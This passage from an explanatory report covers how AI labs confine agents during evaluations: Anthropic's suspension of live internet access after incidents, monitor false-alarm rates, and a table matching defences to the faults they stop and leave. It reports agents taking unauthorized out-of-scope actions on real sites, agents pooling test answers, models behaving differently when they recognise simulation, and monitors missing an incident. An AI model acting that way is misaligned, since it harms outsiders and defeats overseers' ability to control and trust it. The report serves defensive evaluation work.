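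In October, after finding the false police tip and the other cases on real websites, Anthropic went further than its August rules and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Earlier restrictions had covered only cybersecurity tests and some others it considered high-risk. Search Engine Journal reports that the company also abandoned some public evaluations, moved others offline and limited what Claude can do with its web tools. The suspension does not affect web access in customer products.

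Ending the suspension depends on proof that Anthropic's monitoring is reliable, and the company had not announced an end by 5 December 2026. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that on 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, described further measures to secure the systems where the company tests new models, which suggests that the work was not finished.

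### Realism, speed and false alarms

The best argument for keeping some internet access is that developers want to know what an attacker could do with a model after its release, and attackers use the internet. Irregular argues that threat scenarios are less realistic without it, which undercuts the effort to prevent misuse. If an offline test makes a model look weaker than it is, the developer may release it with too few safeguards, which could do more harm than a badly confined test.

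A test with open internet access puts strangers at risk without their consent. Many tests also need much less than the whole internet. AISI's agents needed to download tools, and a server inside the boundary could have supplied a large selection. Simulated registries and websites could replace many of the real services an exercise requires.

Open access can also make a test less accurate, as when AISI's agents shared a GitHub account and OpenAI's agents pooled their answers on a German wiki.

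These replies are persuasive for most hacking exercises but weaker for tests of web research. Developers often compare models on public benchmarks that use the live internet by default. A stored copy of the web makes results easier to repeat, but it can't contain every page an agent might want, and it goes out of date. A model may also recognise a simulated internet and behave differently. Anthropic had this problem when it recreated its incidents, because the simulated people wrote like language models.

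When a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic's August rules offer a workable compromise. The company and the tester first check whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope. Irregular argues for controlled access but also writes that current tools for protecting outsiders from automated, cyber-capable agents are limited. That is a strong reason to keep such tests rare until the tools improve.

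False alarms are a particular problem in long runs. Suppose a run takes 2,000 actions and the monitor flags one harmless action in 1,000. If every flag ends the run and the errors are independent, the monitor will end about 86% of harmless runs. To bring that down to about 2%, it would have to flag only one harmless action in 100,000. Testers under pressure to deliver results in three days may be tempted to switch off a monitor that interrupts most of their work. Pausing the run for a person to check would disrupt the work less than ending it, but someone has to be available at all hours.

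The amount of research time lost is harder to isolate. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. In November, it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company was moving over 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues.

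Those figures overstate what it takes to confine test agents. The spring effort began before Anthropic knew of the incidents, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the November delay. Much of the work protects model weights from theft. The pauses in testing and training, which lasted weeks, are a closer measure. According to NDTV, Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

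Competition makes it harder for one company to accept such drawbacks alone. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some releases and paused some training, but that neither was stopping. Several of the defences are easier to adopt. Rewording a prompt takes minutes, and closing a network that nobody meant to open does not weaken the test.

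### Which defence stops which fault

The evidence for these defences varies in strength. Some are supported only by a documented incident that shows what went wrong without them, while others have also been tested in replays or experiments.

| Defence | Faults it stops | Faults it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic blocked by default | Forgotten openings; invented names that match real sites; searches that leave the exercise | Harmful use of permitted services; flaws in a proxy or package server | Strong: the break-ins from Irregular's exercises all needed the open connection |
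| Keys outside the sandbox | An agent reusing a key it finds in a file | Harmful requests that the proxy allows; keys on other people's systems | Moderate: PocketOS lost its database through a readable token, but Mythos 5 also found tokens on public websites |
| Separate live and practice systems | Tests and repairs that hit real data by mistake | Keys that open both systems; faulty changes that people later move to the live one | Moderate: Replit's single database exposed live records, and PocketOS's shared account defeated its separation |
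| Narrow permissions | Drastic repairs; powers inherited from an employee | Harm within the permission; roles that somebody sets up wrongly | Moderate: Amazon's outage depended on a role that was too broad |
| Confirmation or delay | Immediate, permanent deletion | Careless approval; losses that nobody notices in time; messages already sent | Moderate: Railway's website had a delay that its API lacked, and Cyera estimates that approval would have prevented most of its cases |
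| Stop commands inside and outside | Runs that continue after the task breaks | Harm before the stop; agents that don't ask; accounts and files left elsewhere | Strong for the January run, where the agent tried to stop; mixed for agents already committed to another plan |
| Scope written as an instruction | False claims about the network; uncertainty about what the agent may do | Rules that the model misreads, ignores or gives less weight over time | Moderate: an operator's note stopped Opus 4.7 in reruns, but reminders to Mythos 5 soon lost force |
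| Live monitor that blocks calls | Out-of-scope actions, whichever fault made them possible | Harmful calls that look normal; false alarms | Promising: Anthropic's monitors caught all three main incidents, but the company built them afterwards |
| Offline review of transcripts | Repeated harm from a fault that nobody noticed | The first harm; reasoning that misleads the reviewer | Mixed: Anthropic's monitor caught two of the three incidents and missed Mythos 5 |
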